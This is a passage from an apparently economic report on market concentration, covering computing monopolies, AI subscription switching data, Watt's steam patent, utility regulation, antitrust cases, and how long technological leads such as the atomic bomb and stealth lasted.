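Compulsory connection on fair terms might have preserved competition, but Mueller points out that it would also have weakened the incentive to wire remote villages. Each company wired them partly to gain customers that its rival couldn't reach, and a company gains less from being first into a village if both networks reach everyone.

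### IBM, Microsoft and Google

Several firms have dominated computing markets, and their positions rested on different mixtures of network effects and switching costs. The market shares below are approximate and depend on how the market is defined.

| Firm and market | Peak share | Time above 70% |
|---|---|---|
| IBM, general-purpose computers | 70–80% | Roughly the late 1950s to the early 1970s |
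| Microsoft, operating systems for personal computers | About 95% | Early 1990s to the 2020s |
| Google, web search | About 90% | Since the late 2000s |

IBM depended mainly on switching costs. In 1964 it announced the System/360, a family of mainframes (large computers for businesses and governments) that could run the same software. A customer could move to a bigger IBM machine without rewriting its programs, but often had to rewrite them to switch to another manufacturer. In 1975 a company founded by Gene Amdahl, who had helped design the System/360, began selling machines that ran IBM's own software, which made leaving IBM much easier. Smaller computers hurt IBM more. Customers moved much of their work to minicomputers and then to personal computers, and IBM lost about $8 billion in 1993. It still dominates mainframes, but most computing now happens on other machines.

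Windows benefited from an indirect network effect, because people wanted the operating system with the most programs and developers wrote programs for the system with the most users. The trial court in the government's antitrust case against Microsoft found that about 70,000 programs ran on Windows, while IBM's competing system, OS/2, peaked at about 2,500 programs and 10% of the market.

Netscape's browser threatened this advantage because programs that ran inside it could run on any operating system. Microsoft responded by giving its own browser away, even to Macintosh and Unix users. *Antitrust Similarities and Differences Between Browser Competition and AI Competition* (Chan, Fukushima and Sengupta) explains that Netscape needed browser revenue to recover its development costs, and its paid business collapsed. Windows kept its lead on desktop computers, but Microsoft lost the smartphone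 market. By the time it had a competitive phone system, developers were already writing for the iPhone and Android, so the network effect that had protected Windows now favored Microsoft's rivals.

Google's search engine has almost no direct network effect, since it doesn't become more useful to one person because a neighbour uses it. Trying a competitor takes seconds. Yet Google has held around 90% of searches for well over a decade. It had a better product early on, and its large number of searches helps it improve the results, a feedback loop that may also matter in AI. It also paid to be the default search engine, spending $26.3 billion in 2021 according to evidence in the government's antitrust case. On Microsoft's Edge browser, where Bing is the default, Bing handled about 80% of searches, compared with about 6% in the United States overall. Part of that gap may exist because people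 who like Microsoft's products are more likely to use Edge, but defaults clearly matter. Google is still dominant, though chatbots now answer some of the questions that people used to type into a search engine.

### Do AI customers stay?

An AI assistant looks more like a search engine than a telephone, because its value to one user barely depends on how many others have it. With b near zero, only quality and price remain in the formula. Whether one company can keep the market then depends on how much better its model is and how hard it is for users to switch.

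*Competition in Generative AI* (Egan, Russel and colleagues, 2026) uses credit and debit card records covering 174 million American consumers and 114 billion transactions from January 2021 to April 2026. It tracks the same people's payments to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI over time. To be fairly sure of seeing each person's main card, it includes only months in which that person made at least 20 transactions, which leaves 82 million consumers (Nordqvist, 2026, *Paid AI customers switch providers as new models appear*).

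In April 2026, 2.9% of consumers paid for at least one of the four providers, nearly all of them on plans that cost $30 a month or less. Annual retention ranged from 20% to 45% across the providers. IT之家's *哈佛研究* (2026), a Chinese news report on the paper, reports that OpenAI's was the highest. About 77% of its new subscribers were still paying after a month and about 45% after a year, compared with close to 70% after a year for Netflix and Spotify. In the month that OpenAI or Anthropic released a major model upgrade, the rate at which customers switched or returned to that company rose by about 25%.

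Some people paid for several AI services, but this multihoming became less common as each service became able to do more. On a telephone network, a fall in multihoming could be a sign that the market was tipping. With AI services, customers may instead be dropping subscriptions they no longer need, since paying for both Claude and ChatGPT is a waste if Claude can now do everything they used ChatGPT for.

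Egan and colleagues built a model of demand to separate the possible reasons. It includes each consumer's taste for each provider and the value a second service adds for someone who already has the first. They found that people differ a great deal in how much they want AI, but much less in which company they want it from. Someone who values OpenAI's product tends to value Anthropic's too, with a correlation of 0.89 according to IT之家. The extra value of a second service has also been falling, so consumers increasingly treat the services as substitutes.

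Customers are also very sensitive to price. The report puts the elasticity of demand at about −4.6, so a 1% price rise would reduce the number of paying customers by about 4.6%. If a provider faces that elasticity when it raises its own price, the standard formula for the most profitable price gives a margin over the cost of serving one more customer of 1/4.6, or about 22% of the price. A provider with loyal customers could charge much more. Egan and colleagues conclude that providers will have little lasting pricing power unless one of them builds a model whose quality the others can't match.

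OpenAI nonetheless has a large market share. In April 2026, 2.4% of consumers paid OpenAI and 0.5% paid Anthropic, so OpenAI had about five in six of the people who paid for any of the four services. It also had about 78.5% of the mobile market for AI assistants in December 2025, according to *Three Bets on AIs Future* (2026). Both figures are above the 70% threshold, although they count users rather than sales and ChatGPT is only four years old. Google search has kept a large share even though switching is easy. But most people who start paying OpenAI have stopped a year later, so it has to keep winning customers to maintain its share.

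### Limits of the card data

The retention figures describe new subscribers, who are probably the quickest to leave. YipitData, a company that analyses email receipts, tracked Americans who already had a paid ChatGPT subscription at the end of 2025. Six months later, 80.4% of those who paid only for ChatGPT were still subscribed, as were 72.5% of those who also paid for Claude. Among the 2,439 people who had started with both, 24.7% had kept only Claude and 5.0% only ChatGPT. Established customers stayed at higher rates than the new subscribers in the card data, but ChatGPT was still losing some of its most active customers.

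Card records also can't show where a customer went. Someone who cancels ChatGPT may have moved to Claude, gone back to the free version or got access through an employer, and only the first helps a rival's sales. Free users may behave differently from paying ones. The University of Maryland's Smith School describes a study of app-store data on seven assistants from 2023 to 2025, which found that big launches tended to enlarge the whole category and took few users directly from competitors. A user can add a free app without giving up the assistant they already use.

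The biggest gap in Egan and colleagues' study is business customers, since it covers only American consumers who pay by card. Consumer subscriptions brought in about 60% of OpenAI's revenue at the start of 2026 but only about 20% of Anthropic's, so the study leaves out most of what Anthropic sells. Businesses could be harder to win over because they have more to move when they switch. For now, though, many seem to limit this problem by using several AI providers at once. Asoni, Farronato and colleagues (2025) surveyed business leaders for *Contested Ground* and found that companies do this partly to avoid depending on one provider.

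### What could raise switching costs

A customer who uses a model only to answer standalone questions can easily switch suppliers. Narayanan and Kapur, in *Up the Stack*, note that software can already route requests to whichever company's model a customer prefers. They expect competition to push the price of using a model towards the cost of running it, and AI companies to respond by selling products that are harder to leave. Enterprise software firms have used this approach to keep gross margins of 75% or more for decades.

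Stored information is the most obvious means. An assistant that remembers a user's projects and preferences is more useful to that user than an equally good one that starts from nothing. In the formula, memory raises a, but only for the company that holds it. Google is building something similar by connecting Gemini to Gmail, Photos, YouTube and Search (Lisa, 2026, *Harvard finds just 2.9% of Americans pay for AI*). It already has years of many people's email, so it doesn't have to wait for the memory to build up.

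AI agents that work inside a company could make switching vendors even harder. An agent may learn how the firm handles invoices, which staff approve what, and many unwritten exceptions. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a rival's agent would save the firm $10,000 a month but that teaching it all of this would cost $500,000. The firm would need more than four years to recover the cost, and by then both products would be out of date. Narayanan and Kapur compare such an agent to an employee who can't be fired. They add that much of the relevant data sits in other companies' software, such as Salesforce and SAP, and that open standards for connecting agents could keep them replaceable. Requiring vendors to let customers take their data and agent histories with them would make switching easier, roughly as interconnection would have done for telephones.

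Long contracts and prepaid credits can also keep customers from switching, though lawyers at large companies usually notice such terms before a deal is signed. Bundling is harder to resist. Microsoft can include its Copilot assistant in an office software package that businesses already buy, and Google can do the same with Gemini, so the AI appears to cost nothing extra. OpenAI and Anthropic would then have to persuade customers to pay separately for something they already have, as Netscape failed to do with its browser.

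## Patents, regulation and antitrust

Economies of scale, network effects and switching costs can concentrate a market without government help. But governments have also created monopolies by granting patents, limited what monopolists could charge, and taken dominant firms to court. Even in the best-known cases, it is often hard to tell how much these actions changed the outcome.

### A patent on the best steam engine

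The Newcomen engine, the standard steam engine for most of the eighteenth century, let steam into a cylinder and condensed it with a jet of cold water. This left a partial vacuum, and air pressure pushed the piston down. The cold water also chilled the cylinder, so the engine burned a lot of coal to reheat it for the next stroke. James Watt's engine condensed the steam in a separate vessel, so the cylinder stayed hot.

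Watt patented the separate condenser on January 5, 1769. British patents lasted fourteen years, but by 1775 Watt was still developing the engine and said he hadn't earned enough from it, so he asked Parliament for an extension. Johnson (2016), in *The Myth of Mr Burke and Mr Watt*, found that Edmund Burke opposed the bill but found no evidence that he spoke on it, although popular accounts say he made an eloquent speech against monopoly and lost the vote. Johnson also found that the House of Commons never held a counted vote on the bill. Members rejected an amendment that would have created a kind of compulsory licence, and the act gave Watt control of his invention until 1800.

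Watt and his partner, Matthew Boulton, made their money from royalties. They supplied drawings, supervision and some important parts at cost, then charged a third of what the customer saved on coal by not using a Newcomen engine. The customer kept the rest, so their engine was much more attractive where coal was expensive. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a Newcomen engine burns 1,000 tons of coal a year and a Watt engine of the same power burns 400. In Cornwall, where coal arrived by sea from Wales, a ton might cost £1. A mine there would save £600 a year, pay £200 in royalties and keep £400. A colliery that burned its own waste coal, worth a tenth as much, would keep only £40 a year, which might not cover the extra cost of building Watt's engine.

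Boulton and Watt did well in Cornwall, where they put up 49 pumping engines between 1777 and 1801 (Nuvolari, 2004, *The Making of Steam Power Technology*). But most coal mines kept using Newcomen engines, which were cheaper to build and maintain. The patent covering them had expired in 1733, so anyone could make them.

### How Boulton and Watt got credit for a monopoly

Historians once believed that Boulton and Watt had built nearly every steam engine of their time. John Lord wrote in *Capital and Steam-Power* (1923) that their output represented "the entire steam-engine building of the country", and perhaps of the world. According to an extract on the website of The Hopkin Thomas Project, Lord worked from the firm's own letter books and engine books, which recorded each engine's date, power and owner. He assumed that there were few pirated copies and that builders had stopped making Newcomen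 engines because they wasted so much coal.

Kanefsky and Robey (1980), in *Steam engines in 18th-century Britain*, looked for every engine erected in the country. They traced 2,191, of which Boulton and Watt built 478.

478 / 2,191 = 21.8%

This figure understates the firm's market share, because the total counts engines from 1700 onward and the first successful Watt engine dates from 1775. Nuvolari used an updated version of the list, with 2,279 engines, and grouped most of them by period.

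| Period | Newcomen and Savery engines | Boulton and Watt engines |
|---|---|---|
| 1700–1733 | 97 | 0 |
| 1734–1774 | 442 | 0 |
| 1775–1800 | 616 | 479 |

These groups add up to 1,634 engines. The other 645 were presumably of different designs, or their type or date is unknown. If all 645 belong to the last period, Boulton and Watt built 479 of the 1,740 engines from that period, or 27.5%. If none of them do, the firm built 479 of 1,095, or 43.7%. The historian Jennifer Tann found only 449 Boulton and Watt engines, which would lower both estimates by two or three percentage points.

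The firm therefore falls well short of the 70% threshold for winner-take-all. Its share is based on the number of engines, regardless of size, but to have supplied 70% of the new horsepower, Boulton and Watt's engines would have had to be three to six times as powerful as their competitors' on average.

Lord's mistake is understandable. Boulton and Watt kept excellent records of their own customers, while the local millwrights who built most of the Newcomen engines probably left far fewer. The firm also had a legal monopoly of the separate condenser, which could easily be mistaken for a monopoly of steam power. But builders put up more Newcomen engines between 1775 and 1800 than in the previous 75 years.

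### Did Watt's patent hold back steam power?

Watt's patent may have affected his competitors' inventions more than their sales. Nuvolari describes it as very broad. Watt claimed that it covered a closed cylinder top, the use of steam instead of air to push the piston, and several other features. It was practically impossible to improve much on Newcomen's engine without using one of them.

Jonathan Hornblower, a Cornish engineer, patented a two-cylinder engine in 1781. He found that it worked much better with a separate condenser, which he couldn't use without infringing Watt's patent. Hornblower asked Parliament to extend his own patent so that it would outlast Watt's, but withdrew after Boulton and Watt opposed him. Another engineer, Edward Bull, built simplified copies of Watt's engine. Boulton and Watt sued him, and in 1799 the courts upheld their patent. They then demanded royalties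 from other users of unlicensed engines, who all settled.

Michele Boldrin and David Levine, two economists who oppose patents, argue that Watt's steam engine patent delayed the Industrial Revolution. According to their figures, as summarised in *James Watt* (Cambridge University Press, 2009), Britain added about 750 horsepower of steam engines a year while the patent was in force and about 4,000 a year over the following thirty years. But a growing industry would probably have bought more engines anyway. Construction had also sped up after Newcomen's patent expired, from about 4 engines a year to about 11, and that increase too could have come from either the end of a monopoly or the ordinary spread of a new machine.

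Other scholars think the patent did little harm. High-pressure steam developed only after 1800, but *Strong Steam, Weak Patents, or the Myth of Watt's Innovation-Blocking Monopoly, Exploded* (Selgin and Turner, 2011) attributes the delay to other causes, including a common belief that high-pressure engines were too dangerous, and suggests that Watt's monopoly may even have hastened the technology. *Did James Watt's Patent(s) Really Delay the Industrial Revolution?* (Bottomley, 2021) uses new archival material to argue that Boulton and Watt were reluctant to sue and ultimately willing to license their technology.

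The Cornish case doesn't fully support either side. After the patent expired, Cornish mines stopped ordering from Boulton and Watt, but the mines' engines didn't immediately improve. Nuvolari describes a decade of neglect that ended in 1811, when a group of mine managers began publishing monthly reports on each engine's performance. Engineers copied one another's best ideas, and Richard Trevithick didn't patent his influential high-pressure design of 1812. Between 1821 and the early 1840s, the amount of water an average Cornish engine could raise per unit of coal nearly doubled. Information sharing brought about this improvement after the end of the patent had made it possible.

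Boulton and Watt had no lasting advantage elsewhere either. *Comparative Costs of Leading British Steam Models in Relation to Water Power* describes engine building after 1800 as "far more competitive". Engines from one rival, Fenton, Murray and Wood, cost about the same to run as Boulton and Watt's, at £24 to £25 per horsepower a year. By the 1840s, two-cylinder engines, the arrangement Hornblower had patented, cost less than £15.

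### Electricity, a monopoly in every town

A patent keeps competitors from using an invention, and a franchise, a government's permission to run a service, can keep them out of a place. Early electricity companies needed franchises to put up poles or dig up streets, but American cities often granted them to several companies. According to the economist Burton Behling, 45 companies had the legal right to supply electric light in Chicago in 1907.

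*The Competitive Years*, a history of telephone regulation, notes that cities also allowed duplicate gas lines and streetcars, and that service there tended to get worse. It credits the economist Richard Ely with popularising a broader idea of natural monopoly, under which one supplier could be best for everyone even where several were possible. The usual argument for treating electricity as a natural monopoly is that duplicate wires raise the cost per customer. If it costs $1,000 a year to maintain a line past 100 houses, one company serving them all needs $10 a year from each house. Two companies that each run a line and serve half the houses need $20.

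States began to offer companies a bargain. New York and Wisconsin set up commissions to regulate electricity in 1907, and many other states followed. A company typically got an exclusive territory, and in return the commission decided how much revenue it could collect:

allowed revenue = operating costs + r × capital invested

Here r is the rate of return that the commission considers fair. A company with $10 million of capital, $2 million of operating costs and an allowed return of 7% could collect $2.7 million a year. If it sold 90 million kilowatt-hours, it would charge 3 cents per kilowatt-hour.

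Not everyone thinks states regulated because competition had failed. Gregg Jarrell's *The Demand for State Regulation of the Electric Utility Industry* (1978) found that, before regulation, prices and profits were lower in the states that regulated early than in those that waited, and that both rose afterward. This suggests the companies wanted regulation as protection from competitors. Either way, most households ended up with only one possible supplier.

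### The holding companies

By the 1920s, financiers were buying these local monopolies through holding companies, which exist mainly to own shares in other companies. A holding company could control a large business with little money of its own. Suppose an electricity company has assets of $100 million, funded by $50 million of bonds, $25 million of non-voting shares and $25 million of voting shares. A holding company can control it by buying just over half of the voting shares, for about $12.5 million. If each holding company raises its money in the same proportions, a second can control the first for about $1.6 million, and a third can control the second for about $200,000.

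Regulation gave the people at the top a way to take money out, because a holding company could charge the local company for "management services" and the fee would count as an operating cost. In the earlier example, an unnecessary fee of $270,000 a year would raise the price of electricity by 10%, to 3.3 cents. State commissions could see the local company's bills but had much less power over an owner in another state. In 1927 the Supreme Court ruled that they also had no power over the wholesale price of electricity sold across state lines. Such trade was still a small part of the industry, but Public Utilities Fortnightly's *Federal vs. State Regulation in 1930* (1930) reported that the share of American electricity crossing state lines had grown from about 9% in 1926 to about 15% in 1929.

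Samuel Insull, who controlled the electricity supply of Chicago and many other places, lost his holding companies when they collapsed in 1932. Time magazine wrote that the collapse had drawn attention to practices such as holding companies looting the local companies they owned.

In *North American Co. v. SEC* (1946), the Supreme Court noted that by 1932 thirteen holding company groups controlled three-quarters of the privately owned electricity industry, and the three largest controlled more than 40%. If the three largest had 14% each and the other ten split the rest of the three-quarters equally, the thirteen groups would have added only about 700 points to a national HHI. No group could have been close to 70% of the national market, yet a typical household had only one local supplier, which is an HHI of 10,000.

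President Roosevelt signed the Public Utility Holding Company Act in August 1935, soon after the Federal Trade Commission's *Public utilities. Utility corporations, summary report to Senate* (1935) concluded a long investigation. The act generally restricted each holding company to a single system of connected power plants and lines. Companies fought it in court for years, but the number of registered holding companies fell from 216 to 18 between 1938 and 1958, according to the US Energy Information Administration. The act broke up the national groups but did not give households a choice of supplier. Congress repealed it in 2005.

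### Bell's patents after 1956

Antitrust law can weaken a monopoly's control over a technology without ending the monopoly. In 1949 the Justice Department sued AT&T, which still owned most of the country's telephones, to make it sell its equipment manufacturer, Western Electric. The local Bell companies bought nearly all their equipment from Western Electric, so other manufacturers had few customers.

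The 1956 consent decree settled the US government's antitrust suit against AT&T and let the company keep Western Electric, its manufacturing arm. In return, AT&T had to license its existing patents free of charge to almost any American company and stay out of most businesses other than regulated telecommunications. It therefore gave up the chance to sell computers, as well as royalties on valuable patents, including those on the transistor, which its research arm, Bell Labs, had invented.

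Watzinger, Fackler, Nagler and colleagues measured the effect in *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (2020). The decree covered 7,820 patents, about 1.3% of all US patents then in force. They counted later citations to Bell's patents, since inventors usually cite the patents they build on, and compared them with citations to other patents of the same age and technology class that had as many citations before the lawsuit. Over the first five years, inventions building on Bell's patents increased by about 17%, and small and young companies accounted for most of the increase. Gordon Moore, a co-founder of Intel, later said that the lawsuit had helped the independent semiconductor industry get started.

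But the study found no such increase in telephone equipment. An inventor could now use Bell's patents to design a better switchboard, but the Bell companies would still have bought theirs from Western Electric. Free access to a technology helps competitors only if they can also reach customers. After the government broke up the Bell System in 1984, telecommunications patenting rose, mainly among companies that had never belonged to Bell.

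### The IBM and Microsoft suits

The government's cases against IBM and Microsoft are harder to judge because neither ended in a break-up. The Justice Department sued IBM in January 1969 for monopolising general-purpose computers. The trial began in 1975, and the government dropped the case in January 1982, calling it "without merit".

*Folded, Spindled, and Mutilated* (1983), by IBM's main expert witness, the economist Franklin Fisher, and two co-authors, argued that IBM had simply made better products in a competitive industry. On this view, the suit achieved nothing, and new kinds of computers would have ended IBM's dominance anyway. The timing partly supports this, since minicomputers were already selling well when the government sued.

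Tim Wu, a law professor at Columbia, disagrees, arguing in *Tech Dominance and the Policeman at the Elbow* (2019) that the case made IBM more cautious. IBM announced in 1969 that it would start selling software separately from its computers, which gave independent software companies a chance to compete. Its 1981 personal computer used an operating system from Microsoft, which remained free to sell the system to others. IBM had other reasons for both decisions, including the rising cost of writing software and a rush to get its personal computer to market. Wu's explanation seems more convincing for the software decision, which IBM made while facing a new lawsuit, than for the personal computer.

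The US government sued Microsoft in 1998, and in 2000 a judge ordered the company to split in two. An appeals court agreed in 2001 that Microsoft had broken the law to protect its Windows monopoly, but it overturned the break-up order. Under the final settlement, Microsoft had to share technical information that other companies needed to make their software work with Windows, and it could no longer punish computer makers for promoting rival products. By then, Netscape had lost the browser market to Microsoft, and Windows remained dominant on personal computers for many years.

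The suit may have mattered more in new markets. Wu argues in *The Curse of Bigness* (2018) that Microsoft could have crushed young companies such as Google if it hadn't feared another case. Bill Gates said in 2019 that the lawsuit had distracted Microsoft and that most people would otherwise be using its phone software instead of Android. Gates has a reason to blame the government for a business failure, and Apple and Google also had better products. If he is right, the lawsuit affected competition mainly by taking up executives' time rather than through court-ordered remedies.

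### Government actions that affect AI competition

A September 2025 antitrust ruling against Google addresses both problems from the Bell case, access to technology and access to customers. Judge Amit Mehta, who had found that Google illegally maintained its search monopoly, refused to make it sell its Chrome browser but ordered it to share some search data with qualified competitors, potentially including AI companies. He also barred exclusive deals to distribute Google's search engine, Chrome or its Gemini assistant, although Google can still pay for its products to be the default. The ruling works against concentration, but probably not by much if Google can outbid smaller companies for default placement.

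The US government has also made it harder for Anthropic, a leading AI developer, to compete. The company had asked for assurances that the Pentagon wouldn't use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused to accept restrictions, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label meant to keep risky suppliers out of defence work. In August 2026 a federal court in California found that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. In September a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation 2–1, and that ruling still stood in mid-November (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, 2026). Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case.

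Excluding Anthropic increases concentration in the defence market. If four developers of equal size were competing for contracts and the government excluded one, the HHI would rise from 2,500 to about 3,333. The effect on the wider AI market could be the opposite, since Anthropic is one of the leaders and losing sales would make it less likely to dominate. The majority also accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. Most developers that host their own models have a similar ability, so the ruling could also give the government leverage over Anthropic's competitors.

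Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate any general-purpose AI model offered in the EU, restrict its access to the market, and fine its provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (The Next Web, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*). The €15 million limit applies only to companies with a turnover below €500 million, so a developer with a turnover of €50 million could in theory be fined 30% of it. The cost of complying is also partly fixed, which favours large firms. On the other hand, the law reserves its strictest duties for the most capable models, which few small developers can afford to train. The Commission is also focusing on the leading developers for now. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported in December that it planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI.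 The net effect on concentration is uncertain, but blocking a leading model would open up much more of the market to competitors than a fine would.

A lawsuit filed on November 12, 2026 would have the largest effect of all if it succeeded. Citing California's laws against unfair business practices, Public Citizen and other nonprofits asked a San Francisco court to stop OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division from developing more advanced models (Claims Journal, *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development*, 2026). An order against these five would let companies outside the suit, including Mistral in France and the Chinese developers, catch up, which would probably make the frontier less concentrated. If governments elsewhere imposed similar limits on everyone, however, the existing leaders might keep their positions, because nobody would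 be allowed to train a better model.

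## How long technological leads last

A patent or an exclusive contract protects a leader only where a court will enforce it, and only for a time. Most leads end because a rival learns to do the same thing. The lag is the time a rival takes to match a particular achievement. A leader may stay ahead for much longer than the lag because it can make new advances while rivals copy the old ones, so a firm that is always six months ahead could lead for thirty years.

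### How rivals catch up

Published ideas are usually the cheapest way for rivals to catch up. Physicists published the discovery of nuclear fission in 1939, before governments began to classify such work. *The Temporal Limits of Technological Advantage* (Brow, 2017), a US Air Force thesis on how long military leads last, quotes a September 1945 statement by scientists at Los Alamos, where the US designed the first atomic bombs. They said that the bomb had involved no new fundamental principles and that other countries could probably build one within a few years.

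Employees take knowledge with them when they leave. Detroit's car makers lost staff to dozens of spinoffs, and former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic. California, where both AI companies have their headquarters, generally doesn't enforce contracts that stop people from joining a competitor.

Rivals can also copy a product by taking it apart. In 1944 several American B-29 bombers made emergency landings in the Soviet Far East. The Soviet Union kept them, copied the design almost part by part, and flew its own version in 1947.

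Spies can obtain information that isn't for sale. Most of the world learned about plutonium when the US bombed Nagasaki in August 1945. Soviet scientists had known about it since early 1943 through the physicist Klaus Fuchs, who later spied for them at Los Alamos.

Some leaders license their technology to others, either for royalties or because a government requires it, as the US government did with AT&T's transistor patents in 1956.

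Copying is usually cheaper than the original research because the follower can skip the failures. Suppose a problem has ten plausible solutions, each costing $50 million to test, and the leader finds the right one last. The leader spends $500 million, while a follower who knows which solution worked spends $50 million. Even a follower who knows only that one of the ten works would spend about $275 million on average, and could promise investors that the search will succeed. Nuclear weapons followed this pattern. The Manhattan Project cost about $20 billion in 1996 dollars, some of which paid for research paths that later nuclear states knew to avoid.

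### What slows them down

Much technical skill is tacit, meaning that people learn it through practice and can't fully write it down. Boulton and Watt provided their customers with supervision as well as drawings, because drawings alone didn't produce a good engine. Tacit skill also helps explain why a country can copy foreign technology for decades without catching up. In 1985 the CIA concluded that the Soviet Union, despite heavy spending on research and large-scale theft of Western technology, was unlikely to reduce its dependence on the West without falling further behind.

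Specialised suppliers are another obstacle. A company with the design of an advanced chip would still need the machines that print it, which only one company makes. That company has its own specialised suppliers, so a country trying to do without it has to copy a whole chain of firms.

Secrecy can hide both how a technology works and the fact that it works at all. An engineer on the American stealth programme, which developed aircraft that radar can barely detect, said that part of the reason for secrecy was to keep an adversary from knowing that someone had solved the problem. But a technology has little value until it is used, and a company can't sell a product that nobody knows about.

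Governments can also stop exports. Export controls work best when the leader's country or its allies supply something that rivals can't make, such as the machines that print chips.

### Radar, the atomic bomb and stealth

Brow compared how long leads in three military technologies lasted and how four factors affected them: international politics, scientific and industrial capacity, secrecy, and how well the country fitted the technology into its strategy. His study also gives dates for the hydrogen bomb.

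| Technology | Leader | Period | Length of lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early-warning radar | Britain, over Germany | 1940 | About 9 months |
| Atomic bomb | US, over the Soviet Union | July 1945 to August 1949 | 4 years and 1 month |
| Hydrogen bomb | US, over the Soviet Union | November 1952 to August 1953 | About 9 months |
| Stealth aircraft | US, over everyone | Mid-1980s to 2002 | About 17 years |

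Britain's radar was worse than Germany's, which was more accurate and used shorter wavelengths. Germany also had nearly twice Britain's share of the world's military resources in 1940, by an index that combines troops, military spending, steel, energy and population. But Britain had the specific problem of stopping German bombers, so it connected its radar stations to a central command that sent up fighters only when a raid was coming. German intelligence detected the 12-metre radio waves from British stations, but its commander couldn't believe that anyone would use such a long wavelength for radar. Britain's advantage ended when Germany built an effective air defence system of its own.

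The US had a technical lead in building the atomic bomb, but its leaders overestimated how long it would last. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, expected a monopoly of at least twenty years. As late as 1948 he wrote that the Soviet Union lacked the precision industry and skilled people to build a bomb, but it tested one the following year. Stalin had told the head of the Soviet project to build it quickly and ignore the cost, and Soviet spies had supplied detailed specifications. Brow thinks the Soviet Union would probably have succeeded without the spies, but later.

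The nine-month figure for the hydrogen bomb is probably too low. It is based on the Soviet test of August 1953, but that device was much less powerful than the American one and used a different design. The Soviet Union didn't test a two-stage bomb, the type the US had tested in 1952, until November 1955. The lag was therefore three years if matching the leader means testing the same type of bomb.

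The end of the stealth lead is also hard to date. Brow chose 2002 because that year an American think tank published its first papers on how other countries could keep US forces out of a region. He could have chosen 1999, when Serbia shot down a stealth fighter. The lead was long either way, but the Soviet Union, the rival stealth was meant to defeat, collapsed in 1991, and for about ten years afterward no country with comparable resources tried hard to counter stealth.

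Brow concluded that an unstable international environment and fitting a technology into a strategy matter most, and that secrecy adds only a little time. But he studied only three cases, too few to rank four factors, and chose cases in which somebody had gained a lead. The evidence better fits a simpler pattern, in which leads were short when a rival with similar resources made a serious effort to catch up and long when none did.

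Nuclear weapons are unusually good evidence about how long technological leads last, although they aren't a general-purpose technology and can't show whether one firm will dominate a market. Only governments buy them, and they don't make factories or offices more productive. But a first nuclear test has an exact date, whereas historians can disagree about when one country matched another in steam power. The US also tried very hard to keep its nuclear secrets while the Soviet Union tried very hard to get them. If the US couldn't keep its monopoly for even five years under those conditions, a company that sells its technology to the public should expect a shorter lead, unless its rivals lack the resources to copy it.

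An AI lead could be easier to lose than the US atomic lead, but also quicker to use. Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union information about the bomb, but it still had to build reactors to make plutonium. A thief who copied a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, would have the finished product and need only computers to run it. The US was also slow to turn its atomic lead into a usable force. As late as 1948 it had fewer than 100 bombs and relied on propeller-driven planes to deliver them, whereas a developer with a better AI model can run many copies at once.

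### Britain's telegraph cables

Some leads depend on owning infrastructure rather than on having knowledge that others lack. In the late nineteenth century, Britain built a network of undersea telegraph cables that connected its empire and carried much of the world's long-distance traffic. British companies owned roughly two-thirds of the world's cables in the 1890s, slightly below the 70% threshold for winner-take-all even if they are counted as one firm.

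In a short essay comparing Britain's undersea cable network to AI, the Substack writer aashishreddy describes how Britain cut Germany's cables when war began in August 1914, forcing German messages onto routes that Britain could monitor, censor or block. Germany knew how to make and lay cables, but it lacked a worldwide network of landing sites, relay stations and repair ships, and it couldn't build one during the war.

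This lead lasted for decades, much longer than the atomic monopoly. Other countries eventually got around it by using radio, which needed no cables, and by building their own routes. Britain had used the network as a weapon, which gave them a reason to pay for alternatives. The essay covers only one case and doesn't measure how much Britain gained, but it suggests that the owner of essential infrastructure can keep its lead until someone finds a substitute, even if everyone understands the technology.

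### Adoption instead of invention

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that countries became economic leaders by adopting general-purpose technologies widely, whether or not they invented them. The more common view, which he calls leading-sector theory, is that a country rises by monopolising innovation in a new, fast-growing industry.

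Ding's main counterexample is the period from 1870 to 1913. In the ECIPE podcast interview *How Embracing New Technologies Defines Great Powers*, he explains that Germany dominated chemicals, the most scientific industry of the time, and that American students went there for their doctorates. But Germany never overtook Britain in productivity, while the US did. American schools such as MIT turned chemical engineering into a standard discipline, and their graduates applied the same techniques to petroleum, food preservation and many other industries. He makes a similar argument about Britain's earlier rise, which he attributes more to its many competent mechanics than to inventors such as Watt.

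Adoption takes time because factories and offices have to reorganise, as American factories did for electric motors. Ding says the benefits of the electric dynamo took about four decades to appear. He dates modern AI from 2012, when a program called AlexNet won an image-recognition contest, and doesn't expect it to have a large effect on productivity in any country before 2030. He thinks the US is well placed, partly because he counts 159 universities there that can train an average AI engineer, compared with 29 in China.

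Ding's theory is easier to apply in hindsight. In a review of his *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* in *Asia Policy* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025), Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen pointed out that Ding infers which training systems worked from the fact that technology spread, instead of specifying in advance what an effective system looks like. Daniel Drezner added that nobody can reliably identify a general-purpose technology early on. Ding accepted that he hadn't specified the precise form of these institutions, which ranged from evening lectures to computer science degrees, but replied that they all served to widen the pool of engineers.

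His reply doesn't fully answer the objection, because a theory that recognises good institutions only by their results can't predict much. Still, the German case weakens the idea that the leading inventor wins. AI could also be an exception to Ding's theory, which treats skilled people as the bottleneck. If AI agents can do the engineering work of installing AI, a country may need fewer skilled people.

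### How far ahead the leading AI models are

The two comparisons that matter most for AI are closed models, which only their developers can run, versus open-weight models, and American models versus Chinese ones. They overlap because many of the best open-weight models are Chinese.

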